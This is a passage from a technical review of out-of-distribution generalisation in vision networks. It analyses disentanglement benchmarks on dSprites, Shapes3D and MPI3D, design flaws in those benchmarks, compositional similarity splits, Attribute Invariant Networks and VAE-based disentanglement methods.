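Later work attributes much of the disagreement to network design. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3. The networks differed only in their activation, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. The ReLU network continued at roughly its final slope, which gives about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, far above 9, the largest value in training. A constant prediction outside the training range therefore need not equal either the value at the edge of that range or the mean of the training values.

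Rocha and colleagues trained 15 networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. The outputs of 14 of them grew without limit in both directions, even though a single GELU unit is flat on one side and rises on the other.

Levelling off is a general property of bounded units. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves this for sigmoid units and for tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1. As the input grows, each unit in the first layer approaches one of its limits exponentially fast. The next layer then receives nearly constant inputs, so its outputs also become nearly constant, and the same happens in each later layer until the network's output levels off.

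Layer normalisation can have a similar effect. It rescales the numbers within a layer, separately for each input, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps its expected predictions within a fixed bound for every input. Without it, some training sets make the predictions grow without limit.

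In experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, real networks without layer normalisation continued the local trend at the edge of the training data. Networks with it soon levelled off, even when the target was a straight line and they should have continued the trend. Levelling off can still give smaller errors. When the researchers trained networks to predict a structural property of small proteins and tested them on larger ones, those with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, against 0.31 without.

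Rocha and colleagues conclude that each account is correct in its own setting. Networks with few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation continue their trend beyond the training range, while networks with bounded outputs, normalisation or very many inputs tend to predict a constant. The benchmark has features of both settings because its inputs are images with thousands of pixels but its outputs are unbounded numbers. Two of its architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, use batch normalisation, but after training this is a fixed linear rescaling, so it provides no bound like the one Ziomek and colleagues proved.

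### From pixels to positions

In an appendix experiment, Schott and colleagues gave a readout the true factor values as input instead of a network's internal code, trained it on the restricted range and tested it beyond that range. It extrapolated with an R² of at least 0.99. Copying a number is a linear task, and Xu and colleagues found that networks succeed on such tasks. The failure must therefore arise earlier, when a model turns pixels into a code.

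A simplified example shows how a linear model can still return to the mean. A single white pixel on a 32-by-32 grid replaces the heart, and a model learns the pixel's column using one weight per grid cell and one bias. It trains on the 625 pictures in which the pixel is in columns 0 to 24 and rows 0 to 24. The cells in columns 25 to 31 are black in all of these pictures, so their weights stay at their starting value of zero. When the white pixel is in any of those columns, the model outputs only its bias.

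The size of the bias follows from how training works. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts here from zero and finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights and squared bias. Each trained cell needs a weight equal to its column number minus the bias b, so the sum is smallest when

b = (sum of all 625 column numbers)/(625 + 1) = 7,500/626 = 11.98

The model predicts 12, the training mean, for every withheld column. Its output is linear in the pixels, as Xu and colleagues describe, and constant in the factor, as Kang and colleagues describe. Both accounts can hold for the same model because one concerns changes in the pixels and the other changes in the factor.

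The example does not reproduce modularity. A second output trained to predict the pixel's row would also fall back to about 12 in the unseen columns, whereas the benchmark's models mostly still predict the other factors correctly. The shared filters of a convolutional network may help them do so. Real shapes also cover several columns, so a heart just beyond the training range still overlaps cells whose weights were set in training. Its predicted position would then depend on its size and shape as well as its position, because these determine how much of it lies in unfamiliar cells. Different models would make errors of that kind on the same pictures.

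## Do the benchmark's own choices explain the failure?

A low score can come from the test as well as from the model. If two settings of the factors produce the same picture, or if the label for an unseen value follows no rule that the training pictures could reveal, even an ideal model loses marks. Schott and colleagues checked several such possibilities in their appendices. They had already ruled out the readout as the cause, because it extrapolated almost perfectly when given the true factor values. They did not check how the datasets number their colours, which also matters.

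### Shapes that look the same after a turn

A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so a picture of either shape does not determine its angle. The 40 orientations in dSprites run from 0 to 360 degrees, according to the dataset's TensorFlow documentation. If both ends are included, each step is 360/39 ≈ 9.2 degrees, and ten steps turn a square by 92.3 degrees. The result looks like a turn of only 2.3 degrees, which moves the corners of a small square by less than a pixel. Matthey and colleagues meant every picture in dSprites to be different, but differences this small are of little use to a network in identifying the angle.

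A model that cannot detect such a small rotation scores best by predicting the average of all the angles that fit the image. This limits its R² to about 44% for orientation and about 89% on average over the five factors, even on the random split.

The composition split makes the ambiguity worse. Away from the first three rows and columns, every square in the training set has an orientation index between 0 and 3. Rotating one of these squares by ten more steps gives a nearly identical image, but that image occurs only in the test set, where its label is ten higher. A network that gives the label it learned for the training image is therefore wrong by a quarter of the range.

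Schott and colleagues removed the problem by keeping only angles from 0 to just under 90 degrees, about ten of the 40 orientations. The random-split score then rose to about 100%. On the composition split, DenseNet scored 97.6% and CoordConv, a network whose filters also receive pixel coordinates, scored 99.1%. These results weaken the claim that every model struggles with unseen combinations, at least for simple shapes on an empty background. Pixel coordinates cannot be the only remedy, because DenseNet does not receive them. The smaller range of angles may also have made the task easier.

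Most convolutional networks also scored between 98% and 99.8% on interpolation. If the restricted dataset loses the same share of each factor's values as the original, a network that always answered with the nearest trained value would score about 96%. The networks therefore seem to do slightly better than matching each picture to a close neighbour.

Extrapolation remained hard, with most networks scoring between about 60% and 78%. The table shows the scores that three simple kinds of behaviour would produce. These scores assume that the training set includes 4 of 6 sizes, 8 of 10 orientations and 25 of 32 positions along each axis, and that the network predicts every value seen in training perfectly.

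| Answer for unseen values | Average R² over the test set |
|---|---|
| the true value | 100% |
| the last trained value | 87% |
| the average of the trained values | 11% |

Most networks did worse than a hypothetical one whose predictions stop at the edge of its training range, but far better than one that falls back to predicting the average. Ambiguous angles did not cause this, because Schott and colleagues had removed them.

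### Training settings and altered copies

The researchers may also have trained the networks badly. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A poor choice can make a capable network perform poorly. Schott and colleagues searched for better hyperparameters and separately tried data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures. Neither improved performance, but they tested both only on the plain CNN and only on the extrapolation split.

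This narrow check is fairly persuasive for extrapolation. The CNN predicts almost perfectly on photographs from the random split, so its settings do not stop it from learning the task. Better settings could only change its predictions beyond the last trained value, and the training photographs do not favour any particular predictions there.

Augmentation has a different problem. Shifting a heart to the right changes its position, so the original label becomes wrong unless the researcher corrects it. If the label is corrected, a heart shifted beyond the training range is one of the pictures that the split was meant to withhold. Alterations that leave every factor unchanged, such as faint noise, avoid this conflict but show the network no new sizes or positions.

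The check is much weaker evidence about unseen combinations, because Schott and colleagues did not search for settings on the composition split. On the robot arm, the composition scores of three networks ranged from 26% to 44%, and on the restricted dSprites two architectures nearly solved the split. Performance on this split depends on the architecture, so it may also depend on training.

### Photographs and renderings

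Schott and colleagues claim in their abstract that generalisation drops as the data become more realistic. MPI3D can test this because its simulated copies share every factor with its photographs. The crude copy was made with a fast renderer that simplified surfaces, and the realistic copy was rendered by tracing the light from three lamps.

In an appendix to the benchmark, the same approaches scored similarly on the photographs and on the crude rendered copy. On the extrapolation split, 11 of the 17 approaches scored higher on the photographs, whereas the abstract would lead readers to expect the opposite. That lead means little, since a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 17 tosses about one time in six. Schott and colleagues point instead to rotation in three dimensions and to occlusion, where one part of the scene hides another. Both also occur in the crude renderings.

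The difference is small even though networks do respond to the change in appearance. Gondal and colleagues found that internal codes learned on simulated images transferred poorly to real ones, but the ranking of methods carried over. When they picked the method and settings that did best on the crude copy, their choice beat a random one on the photographs 78% of the time, against 72% when they chose on the realistic copy. Withholding the same values does about the same damage in either version. The abstract's claim may still hold for scenes with more complicated geometry, but the benchmark results are no reason to blame photographic detail.

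Studies of more realistic scenes also suggest that the choice of factor matters a great deal. In *What makes domain generalization hard?*, Madan, You and colleagues (2022) rendered 15 photorealistic versions of a set of indoor scenes, keeping the geometry fixed and changing only the lighting, materials or viewpoint. Recognition models coped easily with new lighting but struggled with new materials and viewpoints, whereas people did equally well on all three. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested networks that steer a car through a photorealistic simulator, varying the type of scene, season, weather, time of day and kinds of road user. Moving from country roads to a city reduced performance by about 31%, as did moving from day to night, but moderate rain reduced it by only about 7%. Night is also a change of lighting, so new lighting is not always easy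 to handle. The difficulty depends on how much of the scene remains visible. When three factors changed at once, all single-frame networks without features from a pretrained model fell below 50% success.

### Colours as numbers

The benchmark's networks predict every factor as a number, even object colour. This is harmless for colours that occur in training, because the network can memorise their numbers, but it can infer an unseen colour's number only if that number follows from something visible. Schott and colleagues recognise the problem and state that they do not split factors without a natural order. However, their list of withheld values for MPI3D includes one object colour and one background colour in both the interpolation and the extrapolation split.

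Neither factor appears to have such an order. The table combines the numbering in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MPI3D-real* with the red, green and blue intensities that Gondal and colleagues give for each colour.

| Number | Object colour | Red, green, blue | Split that withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | 255, 255, 255 | none |
| 1 | green | 0, 255, 0 | none |
| 2 | red | 255, 0, 0 | none |
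| 3 | blue | 0, 0, 255 | interpolation |
| 4 | brown | 153, 76, 0 | none |
| 5 | olive | 210, 210, 80 | extrapolation |

Nothing in the images would lead a network trained on the first five colours to answer 5 for olive. On the colour wheel, olive lies a third of the way from brown (4) to green (1), which suggests 3. In brightness it lies about halfway between white (0) and green (1), which suggests roughly 0.5. Gondal and colleagues list the colours in a different order in their paper. In a later version of the dataset, which shows everyday objects, olive is number 2. The order of the backgrounds, purple (0), sea green (1) and salmon (2), is just as arbitrary.

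If a numbered list of colours skips 3, a person could guess that a new colour is probably number 3. That guess depends on knowing how people number lists rather than what pictures look like, and training on squared error does nothing to teach it to a network.

The effect on the extrapolation score is large. Every picture of an olive object is in the test set, so olive objects make up at least a sixth of it, and salmon backgrounds make up at least a third. Suppose a network predicts everything else perfectly and, for these two colours, predicts the average of the training numbers, which is a sensible guess when nothing in the picture identifies the right number. Its R² would be at most 49% for object colour and −13% for background colour, and its average over the seven factors would be at most 77%. It would therefore lose at least 23 points for a reason unrelated to its ability. If it predicted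 the nearest training number instead, it would lose at least 8 points.

The estimate of about −43% for the CNN's score on size, camera height and joints assumed that the colours stayed in range, as the stated rule requires. With the colour scores just given, that estimate rises to about −2%. The CNN's low average on this split is therefore much weaker evidence that an unfamiliar factor makes familiar ones harder to predict.

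On the interpolation split, the same defect can have almost no effect on the score. The trained backgrounds have the numbers 0 and 2, so a network that has learned nothing about sea green and outputs their average gets exactly 1, the correct label. For blue, the average of the trained numbers is 2.4, close to the correct 3. Such a network would lose less than one point on the two colours together, though one that gave sea green the number for purple or salmon would lose more. Because a network can score this well without having learned the colours, right answers here are as weak evidence about a model as wrong ones.

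The withheld colours also lower the baseline set by a simple network. A network that misses camera height and both joints by one step would average 78% only if it read both colours correctly. If it also missed both colours by one step, it would average 52%. The CNN and ResNet-50 are still far below 52% on the interpolation split, but DenseNet is not.

All this is inferred from the documents and depends on the list of withheld values being right. The same appendices contain a table with its training and test headings swapped, so the list may be wrong too, and the experiments may have followed the stated rule. Anyone with the code could settle this by counting the olive objects in the training set.

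The defect cannot explain the composition results on MPI3D, because that split withholds no colour and the arm's design rules out ambiguous poses. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) still reports experiments with the split on both Shapes3D and MPI3D.

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), which shares some authors with the benchmark, had already scored unseen colours in a way that avoids the problem. A small model predicts the factors of pictures with an unfamiliar object colour, and the score is its average error over all the factors except colour. The score shows whether the new colour disturbs the prediction of shape or position, which is a question with a definite answer, but not whether the model identifies the colour itself.

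### Hues that wrap round

Shapes3D numbers its colours more sensibly. Burgess and Kim describe ten hues, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, for the floor, the wall and the object. But hue is a position on the colour wheel, so 0 and 1 are the same red. In a doctoral thesis, Tonnaer classes all three hue factors as cyclic. If the ten values included both 0 and 1, the first and last colours would be identical, and no model could reach an R² much above 51% on any hue. Most models score 99 to 100% on the composition split, so the hues must stop at 0.9, one step short of the full circle.

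The extrapolation split withholds the last two hues, 8 (violet) and 9 (pink), which lie between hue 7 (blue) and hue 0 (red) on the colour wheel. Their colours therefore fall between two trained values, but their labels lie above the trained range. A network that interpolated smoothly from blue to red would predict about 4.7 for the violet and 2.3 for the pink, giving an R² of about −240% on the withheld hues. A network that predicted 7 for both would score 70%.

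This is a milder fault than the one in MPI3D, because the training pictures do contain the rule that each step round the wheel adds one to the label. A model that had learned the rule could continue it to 8 and 9. But it would also need to know that the numbering breaks between pink and red, which the training pictures do not show. Part of the extrapolation loss on Shapes3D therefore reflects a convention about where the numbering starts.

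Orientation in dSprites wraps in the same way. If its range includes both 0 and 360 degrees, each shape looks the same at the first and last orientations. The extrapolation split puts the first orientation in the training set with the label 0 and the last in the test set, where only 39 counts as correct.

Limiting the angles to less than 90 degrees fixes this for hearts and ellipses but not for squares, which look the same again after a 90-degree turn. A square at 83 degrees looks like one turned 7 degrees the other way, so a network that treats similar pictures alike will predict too small an angle for it. If this happened with every square at an unseen angle, the network whose predictions otherwise stop at the edge of the training range would fall from 87% to about 80%. Most of the networks scored between 60% and 78%, so they also make errors on size and position, which do not wrap around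 and whose labels follow a rule that is visible in the training pictures.

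## Did a second benchmark of 5,000 models confirm the result?

Some of the 2021 benchmark's weaknesses came from its design, which turned colours into arbitrary numbers, required models to predict angles that the image does not determine, and withheld combinations of only a few factors. In 2025, Camposampiero and colleagues built a second benchmark without these problems and trained more than 5,000 models on it. They also found that vision networks generalise poorly to unseen combinations. However, the scores depended heavily on which values had appeared together in training, and scores on the robot arm were much higher than in 2021.

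### How unfamiliar is a combination?

Earlier studies of unseen combinations are hard to compare because in some, a test picture might share only one factor value with the most similar training picture, while in others it shared all but one. The 2025 benchmark makes this overlap explicit with the *compositional similarity index*, c, which the test designer sets in advance. The index is the smallest number of labelled factor values that any test combination shares with its nearest training combination.

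Camposampiero and colleagues explain the index with Shapes3D, using size, shape and object colour as the three labelled factors. The floor and wall colours also vary, but the network does not have to predict them. All combinations of the labelled factors form a cube with one axis per factor.

With c = 2, the designer withholds one corner of the cube of factor combinations, such as the corner containing small blue cubes. The training set still has small cubes in other colours, small blue objects of other shapes and blue cubes of other sizes, each of which shares two values with a small blue cube. With c = 1, the designer also withholds the blocks next to the corner, so the training set has no small cubes, small blue objects or blue cubes. A small blue cube then shares at most one value with any training picture.

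The difference matters for a network that has learned "small cube" as a single pattern, without separating size from shape. It can pass the test at c = 2, because it has seen small cubes in other colours, but not at c = 1. With I labelled factors, the index gives a ladder of four levels:

| Index | What training lacks | Name of the level |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | some single values | extrapolation |
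| c = 1 | some pairs of values | disentangled composition |
| c from 2 to I − 1 | only some larger groups of values | entangled composition |
| c = I | nothing | in-distribution |

### One split for all factors

To build a split, the designer sets a threshold for each labelled factor. Values at or above the threshold are "upper" values. The procedure then has three steps:

1. List every group of c + 1 labelled factors.
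2. For each group, remove from the training set every picture in which all the factors in the group have upper values.
3. Use the removed pictures as the test set.

A training picture therefore has at most c upper values, and a test picture has at least c + 1. Suppose that one of the four shapes, two of the eight sizes and three of the ten object colours are upper values. At c = 2, the test set is 1/4 × 1/4 × 3/10, or 1.9%, of the pictures. With the same thresholds, it is 17.5% at c = 1 and 61% at c = 0. The researchers therefore change the thresholds with c, aiming to keep about 60% of the pictures for training.

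The older method tests one pair of factors at a time and trains a new network for each pair. Six factors make 15 pairs, so every architecture needs 15 training runs for each random seed. The new procedure needs one run per seed, however many factors there are.

The index describes only the most unfamiliar test pictures. A test picture with m upper values shares I − m + c values with its nearest training picture, because m − c of its upper values must change to match a training picture. Most test pictures have only c + 1 upper values. With the Shapes3D thresholds at c = 1, about 68% of the test pictures share four of their five labelled values with some training picture, and only 0.4% share just one. The c = 1 setting is hard because two upper values never occur together in training, even when everything else about the picture is familiar.

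The 2021 composition split on MPI3D therefore looks harder than the mild test Camposampiero and colleagues class it as. Its withheld poses are pairs of joint positions that never occur together in training, as at c = 1 for those two factors.

### Datasets, networks and scoring

The benchmark uses six datasets. The researchers dropped a factor from the labels when its value was ambiguous in the picture, as orientation is in dSprites. On MPI3D they dropped object size because it has only two values, so a threshold would have put half the pictures on each side.

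| Dataset | Pictures | Labelled factors |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | white shapes on black | shape, size, two positions |
| I-RAVEN | simple shapes from a visual reasoning test | shape, size, colour |
| Shapes3D | a solid in a coloured room | floor, wall and object colour, size, shape |
| CLEVR | detailed renderings of solids | shape, size, material, colour |
| Cars3D | low-resolution renderings of cars | car type, orientation, elevation |
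| MPI3D | photographs of objects on a robot arm | object colour, shape, camera height, background, two joints |

The networks include the multilayer perceptron, ResNets and DenseNets from the 2021 study, and several newer designs, including ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the Swin Transformer. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. ViT splits an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, while Swin limits this exchange to nearby patches. The researchers also fine-tuned two ResNets and a DenseNet that had been pretrained on other images.

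These networks treat every value of a factor as a separate class, score each class and pick the highest, whereas the 2021 networks predicted factor values as numbers. Because classification needs no order among the values, the split can withhold combinations that involve shape or object colour without relying on how the dataset numbers the shapes or colours.

The measure of success is exact-match accuracy, which counts a picture as correct only if every label is right. If a network gets each of six labels right 90% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all six right only 53% of the time. On MPI3D the six labels have 518,400 possible combinations, so a network is very unlikely to get a picture right by guessing. R² gives partial credit for near misses and for each correct factor, so the 2021 and 2025 scores can't be compared directly.

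### Unseen values

At c = 0, where every test picture has at least one value that never occurred in training, average accuracy was 0% for every architecture on every dataset, except for one average of 0.01%.

Classification makes this result almost inevitable. During training, each picture changes the score of class k in proportion to

(1 if k is the correct class, otherwise 0) − p

where p is the probability that the network currently gives to k. For a class that never occurs, the first term is always 0, so every training picture pushes its score down. The network ends up practically never choosing that class. Exact match then marks the whole picture wrong, even if the network reads all the other factors correctly.

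The failure at c = 0 is therefore weak support for the 2021 extrapolation result. The regression networks of Schott and colleagues could have continued a trend to a number beyond their training range, so their failure was informative, but a classifier has no trend to continue. The c = 0 level also withholds some shapes and object colours, which no network could be expected to name from the pictures alone.

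### Unseen combinations

The clearest evidence that c matters comes from Shapes3D. The single networks trained from scratch, excluding the multilayer perceptron, scored between 74% and 88% at c = 1 and all scored above 98% at c = 2. The amount of training data hardly changed, since the thresholds leave 57% of the pictures for training at c = 1 and 62% at c = 2.

dSprites has a wider gap. At c = 1 most of the same networks scored between 19% and 38%, with one DenseNet at 56%. At c = 2 ten of the thirteen reached 94% or more. The listed thresholds, however, leave only 32% of the pictures for training at c = 1, against 62% at c = 2. If the list is right, the networks at c = 1 also had half as much data. One different digit in the threshold for the two positions would bring the 32% up to 59%, so this may be a misprint.

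On MPI3D, the scores do not rise steadily with c. The training shares in the table are calculated from the listed thresholds, and the accuracies are averages over three seeds.

| c | Pictures in training | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 54% | 41.6% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 63% | 55.6% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 74% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 59% | 65.5% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 71% | 96.0% | 97.9% |

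The dip at c = 4 occurs in every architecture that learned the task, but the training set is also smaller there. Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the effect of c entirely to the similarity between training and test pictures, because they take the size and variety of the training data to be fixed. That is not the case on MPI3D, where accuracy follows the training share about as closely as it follows c. The ladder is well supported on Shapes3D, but the MPI3D design cannot separate the effect of similarity from that of the training data.

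A few networks also do worse as the test gets easier. On I-RAVEN, the smaller Swin Transformer fell from 28% at c = 1 to 2% at c = 2, although it fitted the training pictures almost perfectly. Some other low scores on I-RAVEN reflect failed training. One ConvNeXt scored 0% at c = 2 on both the training and test pictures, so its test score is not evidence about how well it generalises to unseen combinations.

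### Pairs that networks confuse

The researchers checked their procedure against the older pair-by-pair method, which accounts for more than 3,600 of the training runs. For each pair of factors, they withheld about 10% of the combinations and trained networks to predict only those two factors. Accuracy on the new split was 11.6% lower on average, which is to be expected because it withholds 40% of the pictures and requires the networks to predict more labels. The networks ranked in much the same order under both methods, with the multilayer perceptron last.

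In the pair-by-pair results, almost every architecture failed on new combinations of shape and size, on every dataset that varies both. On dSprites, 14 of 18 single networks scored exactly 0% on the withheld shape and size combinations, and the best scored 18%, though nearly all were perfect on familiar combinations. The 2021 composition split on dSprites kept every combination of shape and size in training, so it could not detect this failure. On Shapes3D, by contrast, the networks did well on new combinations of size with object colour or wall colour.

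*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Networks tested on new MPI3D combinations were nearly perfect on colour but worse on shape. This fits Schott and colleagues' view that the layout of the pictures explains the Shapes3D results, since shape and size both change an object's outline.

### Longer training and other remedies

Networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data, which researchers call grokking. Camposampiero and colleagues looked for this by training a ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as many steps as usual (on Cars3D, 60,000 passes through the data instead of 250), but found no delayed generalisation. In the best cases, accuracy on unseen combinations levelled off below 100%, and in the worst, the network also got worse on familiar ones. Too little training is therefore an unlikely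 cause of the failures, but the experiment covered only one architecture, a few pairs of factors, two seeds and three datasets (dSprites, I-RAVEN and Cars3D, but not MPI3D).

Replacing the ReLU with a version that has an adjustable slope for negative inputs helped some networks. ResNet-50 gained 32 points on I-RAVEN and an average of 13 across four datasets, but both ConvNeXt networks lost a little on average and the DenseNets showed no consistent change.

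Some of the measured failure also comes from the choice of when to stop training. The researchers kept the version of each network that did best on familiar combinations. In the pair-by-pair tests, the best version from any point in training scored about nine points higher on the unseen combinations, though an experimenter could not have picked it without looking at the test.

### Why the robot arm looks easier than in 2021

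The two benchmarks broadly agree on dSprites and Shapes3D, but the newer scores are much better on MPI3D. ResNet-50 had an R² of 26.3% on the 2021 composition split, while its exact-match accuracy in 2025 was 45.5% at c = 1 and 95.1% at c = 5. Camposampiero and colleagues say the cause of the gap is hard to pinpoint, and name three differences: classification instead of regression, image preparation, and the choice of networks.

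The change of task probably matters. R² can be negative, so one badly predicted joint can drag down a network's average, whereas an exact-match score cannot fall below zero. A regression network can also predict a value between two plausible answers and match neither, while a classifier has to choose one.

Two other differences probably matter more. The 2021 split left about 30% of the pictures for training, whereas the 2025 splits with c of 1 or more leave between 54% and 74%. The 2021 split also withheld only combinations of the two joints' positions, about 1,100 of the arm's 1,600 poses. The 2025 split at c = 1 withholds just 36 poses, those with both joints in the last six of their 40 positions, but it also withholds combinations of colour, shape, camera height and background.

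When c is 2 or more, every pair of values and every pose of the arm occurs in training. The scores of 95% and above on MPI3D come from such splits, so they do not contradict the 2021 finding that networks misread unfamiliar poses. The closest match to the 2021 test is c = 1, where ResNet-50 still gets more than half of the pictures wrong. Running the 2025 classifiers on the 2021 split would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the change of task.

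### One network for each factor

In an ordinary network, the errors on every label adjust the same filters. A filter can learn to respond to small cubes in particular, which helps with both size and shape as long as the combinations are familiar. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore also tested *explicitly disentangled* networks, which have a complete ResNet-18 for each labelled factor. Each ResNet-18 is trained only on the errors for its own factor, so errors on colour don't adjust the filters used to predict shape.

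They also changed the last step. Each value of a factor has a fixed vector, neighbouring values have similar vectors, and the network's answer is the value whose vector is most similar to its output. The score at c = 0 was still 0%, although the similarity between an unseen size's vector and those of neighbouring sizes might have been expected to help. The probable reason is that training treats the vectors of unseen values as wrong answers for every picture.

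At c = 1, separate networks beat a single ResNet-18 on all six datasets. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 96.1% on Shapes3D, from 21.4% to 61.3% on dSprites and from 41.6% to 70.8% on MPI3D. The advantage largely disappears when all pairs and most larger groups are familiar. On MPI3D at c = 5, the separate networks scored 97.1%, against 96.0% for ResNet-18 and 97.9% for DenseNet-161.

The researchers acknowledge that separate weights do not make the factors independent. At c = 1 a training picture has at most one upper value, so an object with an upper colour never has an upper shape. A network that predicts only shape still receives the whole picture, so it can learn to use colour to rule out upper shapes. This shortcut always works in training but fails on every test picture that combines an upper colour with an upper shape.

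### Attribute Invariant Networks

Six separate networks have six times as many weights as one. Camposampiero and colleagues present ordinary networks as economical with weights but poor at generalising, and fully separate networks as the reverse. Their compromise is the *Attribute Invariant Network*, which works in three stages:

1. Each factor has its own first convolutional layer, which turns the picture into a separate set of features.
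2. A shared body, the rest of the ResNet-18, processes each set of features on its own with the same weights.
3. Each factor has its own final layer, which turns the result into scores for the classes.

The sets of features never mix, so the first layer for shape plays no part in predicting colour, and an error on colour does not change that layer during training. The researchers prove this property, but only for the first layers, and all the errors still change the shared body. The proof does not guarantee that the finished network's answer for shape stays the same when the colour changes, which is the invariance that gives the design its name.

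The extra weights amount to about 3.2% for each factor after the first, or 6.4% for three factors and 16% for six. Camposampiero and colleagues compare this with an overhead of up to 600% for fully separate networks, but 600% is the total size of six networks relative to one, so the overhead is 500%.

The table gives accuracy at c = 1 for three designs built on ResNet-18.

| Design | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
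|---|---|---|---|---|
| single network | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Attribute Invariant Network | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| one network per factor | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

The Attribute Invariant Network gains 23.43 percentage points over the single network on average. The gain averages about 27 points on the four datasets in the table, so if the overall average covers all six datasets, the gain on Shapes3D and dSprites averages about 17 points. Fully separate networks gain about 31 points on average, so the Attribute Invariant Network gets about three quarters of that gain with a small fraction of the extra weights.

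The comparison with ResNet-18 overstates the new design's advantage on one dataset, MPI3D. An ordinary DenseNet-161 scores 57.9% there and a DenseNet-121 scores 54.9%, both slightly above the Attribute Invariant Network, although neither separates factors. On I-RAVEN, Cars3D and CLEVR, the Attribute Invariant Network beats every ordinary network in the benchmark, by 21, 4 and 15 points.

In a final experiment, the researchers made MPI3D messier by altering two labels at random in 10% of the training pictures and removing the labels for object colour and one joint, although both still varied. At c = 1, ResNet-50 scored 38.1%, the Attribute Invariant Network 46.8% and the separate networks 71.1%. At c = 2 and c = 3, the Attribute Invariant Network matched the separate networks, scoring 67.6% and 83.7%, while ResNet-50 scored 57.8% and 75.2%.

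## Does learning separate codes for separate factors help?

Camposampiero and colleagues separated the factors by giving each one its own network. Other researchers have instead tried to learn a disentangled internal code, with a separate number for each factor. Suppose the training pictures show squares only on the left but hearts and ellipses on both sides. The code for a square on the right then combines familiar numbers, the shape number of a square and the position number of a heart on the right. A readout that uses only the shape number would recognise the square, although the combination is new.

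### How the methods work

The benchmark of Schott and colleagues includes four methods of this kind. Three are variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder turns the picture into a code of ten numbers and a decoder redraws the picture from the code. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × D

where D measures how far the distribution of the code is from a fixed bell-shaped one whose ten numbers are independent of each other. The first method, β-VAE, sets β above 1. This pushes the code towards independent numbers but makes the redrawn pictures less accurate. It trains on single pictures without labels, which in theory cannot reveal the true factors unless the researcher adds further assumptions.

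The other methods train on pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors. Ada-GVAE compares the two codes and, where a number hardly differs between them, replaces it in both with the average, so that whatever the pictures share ends up in the same numbers. SlowVAE treats a pair like two moments in a film and favours codes in which most numbers barely change and a few change a lot. PCL (permutation-contrastive learning) has no decoder and learns its code by distinguishing true pairs from pairs of unrelated pictures.

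All four encoders train only on pictures from the training split, and the readout on their frozen codes is a small multilayer perceptron.

### Scores in the 2021 benchmark

The table gives R² scores in percent and includes a plain CNN trained on labels for comparison. The dSprites scores are for the version with angles below 90 degrees.

| Method | MPI3D, random | MPI3D, composition | dSprites, composition | dSprites, interpolation | dSprites, extrapolation |
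|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 79.4 | −6.2 | 4.3 | 94.8 | 29.5 |
| Ada-GVAE | 64.5 | −3.3 | 9.3 | 92.9 | 74.4 |
| SlowVAE | 89.0 | −16.6 | 58.9 | 99.5 | 77.1 |
| PCL | 95.8 | 10.7 | 45.3 | 99.6 | 77.5 |
| CNN with labels | 99.8 | 34.7 | 53.3 | 99.7 | 78.4 |

On the robot arm, all four methods do worse than the CNN on unseen combinations of joint positions. Part of the gap already exists on the random split. The CNN has the same layers as the encoders, so this part must come from training without labels. A decoder can redraw most of a photograph correctly while leaving out the small object at the tip of the arm. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because PCL loses 85 points between the random and composition splits, while the CNN loses only 65.

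On dSprites, SlowVAE and PCL roughly match the CNN. On the original version with all 40 orientations, PCL has the best interpolation score of all 17 approaches (86.4%) and SlowVAE the best extrapolation score (66.7%), each by about two points. Schott and colleagues' conclusion that these methods bring no improvement is still a fair summary. On composition, DenseNet and CoordConv, the two best networks trained with labels, score nearly 40 points or more above SlowVAE.

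Among the four methods, however, codes that separate the factors better also tend to give better scores. Schott and colleagues measured separation with the DCI disentanglement score, which is 1 if each number in the code helps to predict only one factor. Its correlation with the readout's R² is 0.63, so it accounts for about 40% of the variation in R². This is weaker support for disentanglement than the correlation suggests, because they computed the DCI score on the codes of test pictures as well as training pictures, so a code that breaks down on the test pictures gets both a low DCI score and a low R².

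The readout extrapolates almost perfectly when it is given the true factor values instead of a learned code. It scored at least 99.6% on every split of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. This held even when Schott and colleagues reversed the signs of the inputs, a check they ran because some methods can recover a factor only up to its sign. A code that stayed disentangled on the test images would therefore be enough for the readout to generalise.

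But this experiment assumes the hard part is already done. For an olive object, for example, it gives the readout the number 5, which can't be inferred from the picture. It also leaves out codes that stretch or mix the factors, which are all that some of the methods are guaranteed to find.

### What the decoders draw

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested unseen combinations by asking VAEs to redraw them. They trained six models with different pressures towards disentanglement and set three conditions of increasing difficulty:

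- *Recombination to element* withholds one small block of combinations. On dSprites, they cut each factor's range into three parts, which gives 3⁵ = 243 blocks, and removed one block of ellipses in a corner of the picture.
- *Recombination to range* withholds every picture with a certain pair of values, such as all squares in the right half. That is a sixth of dSprites.
- *Extrapolation* withholds everything beyond a threshold, such as all shapes in the right half.

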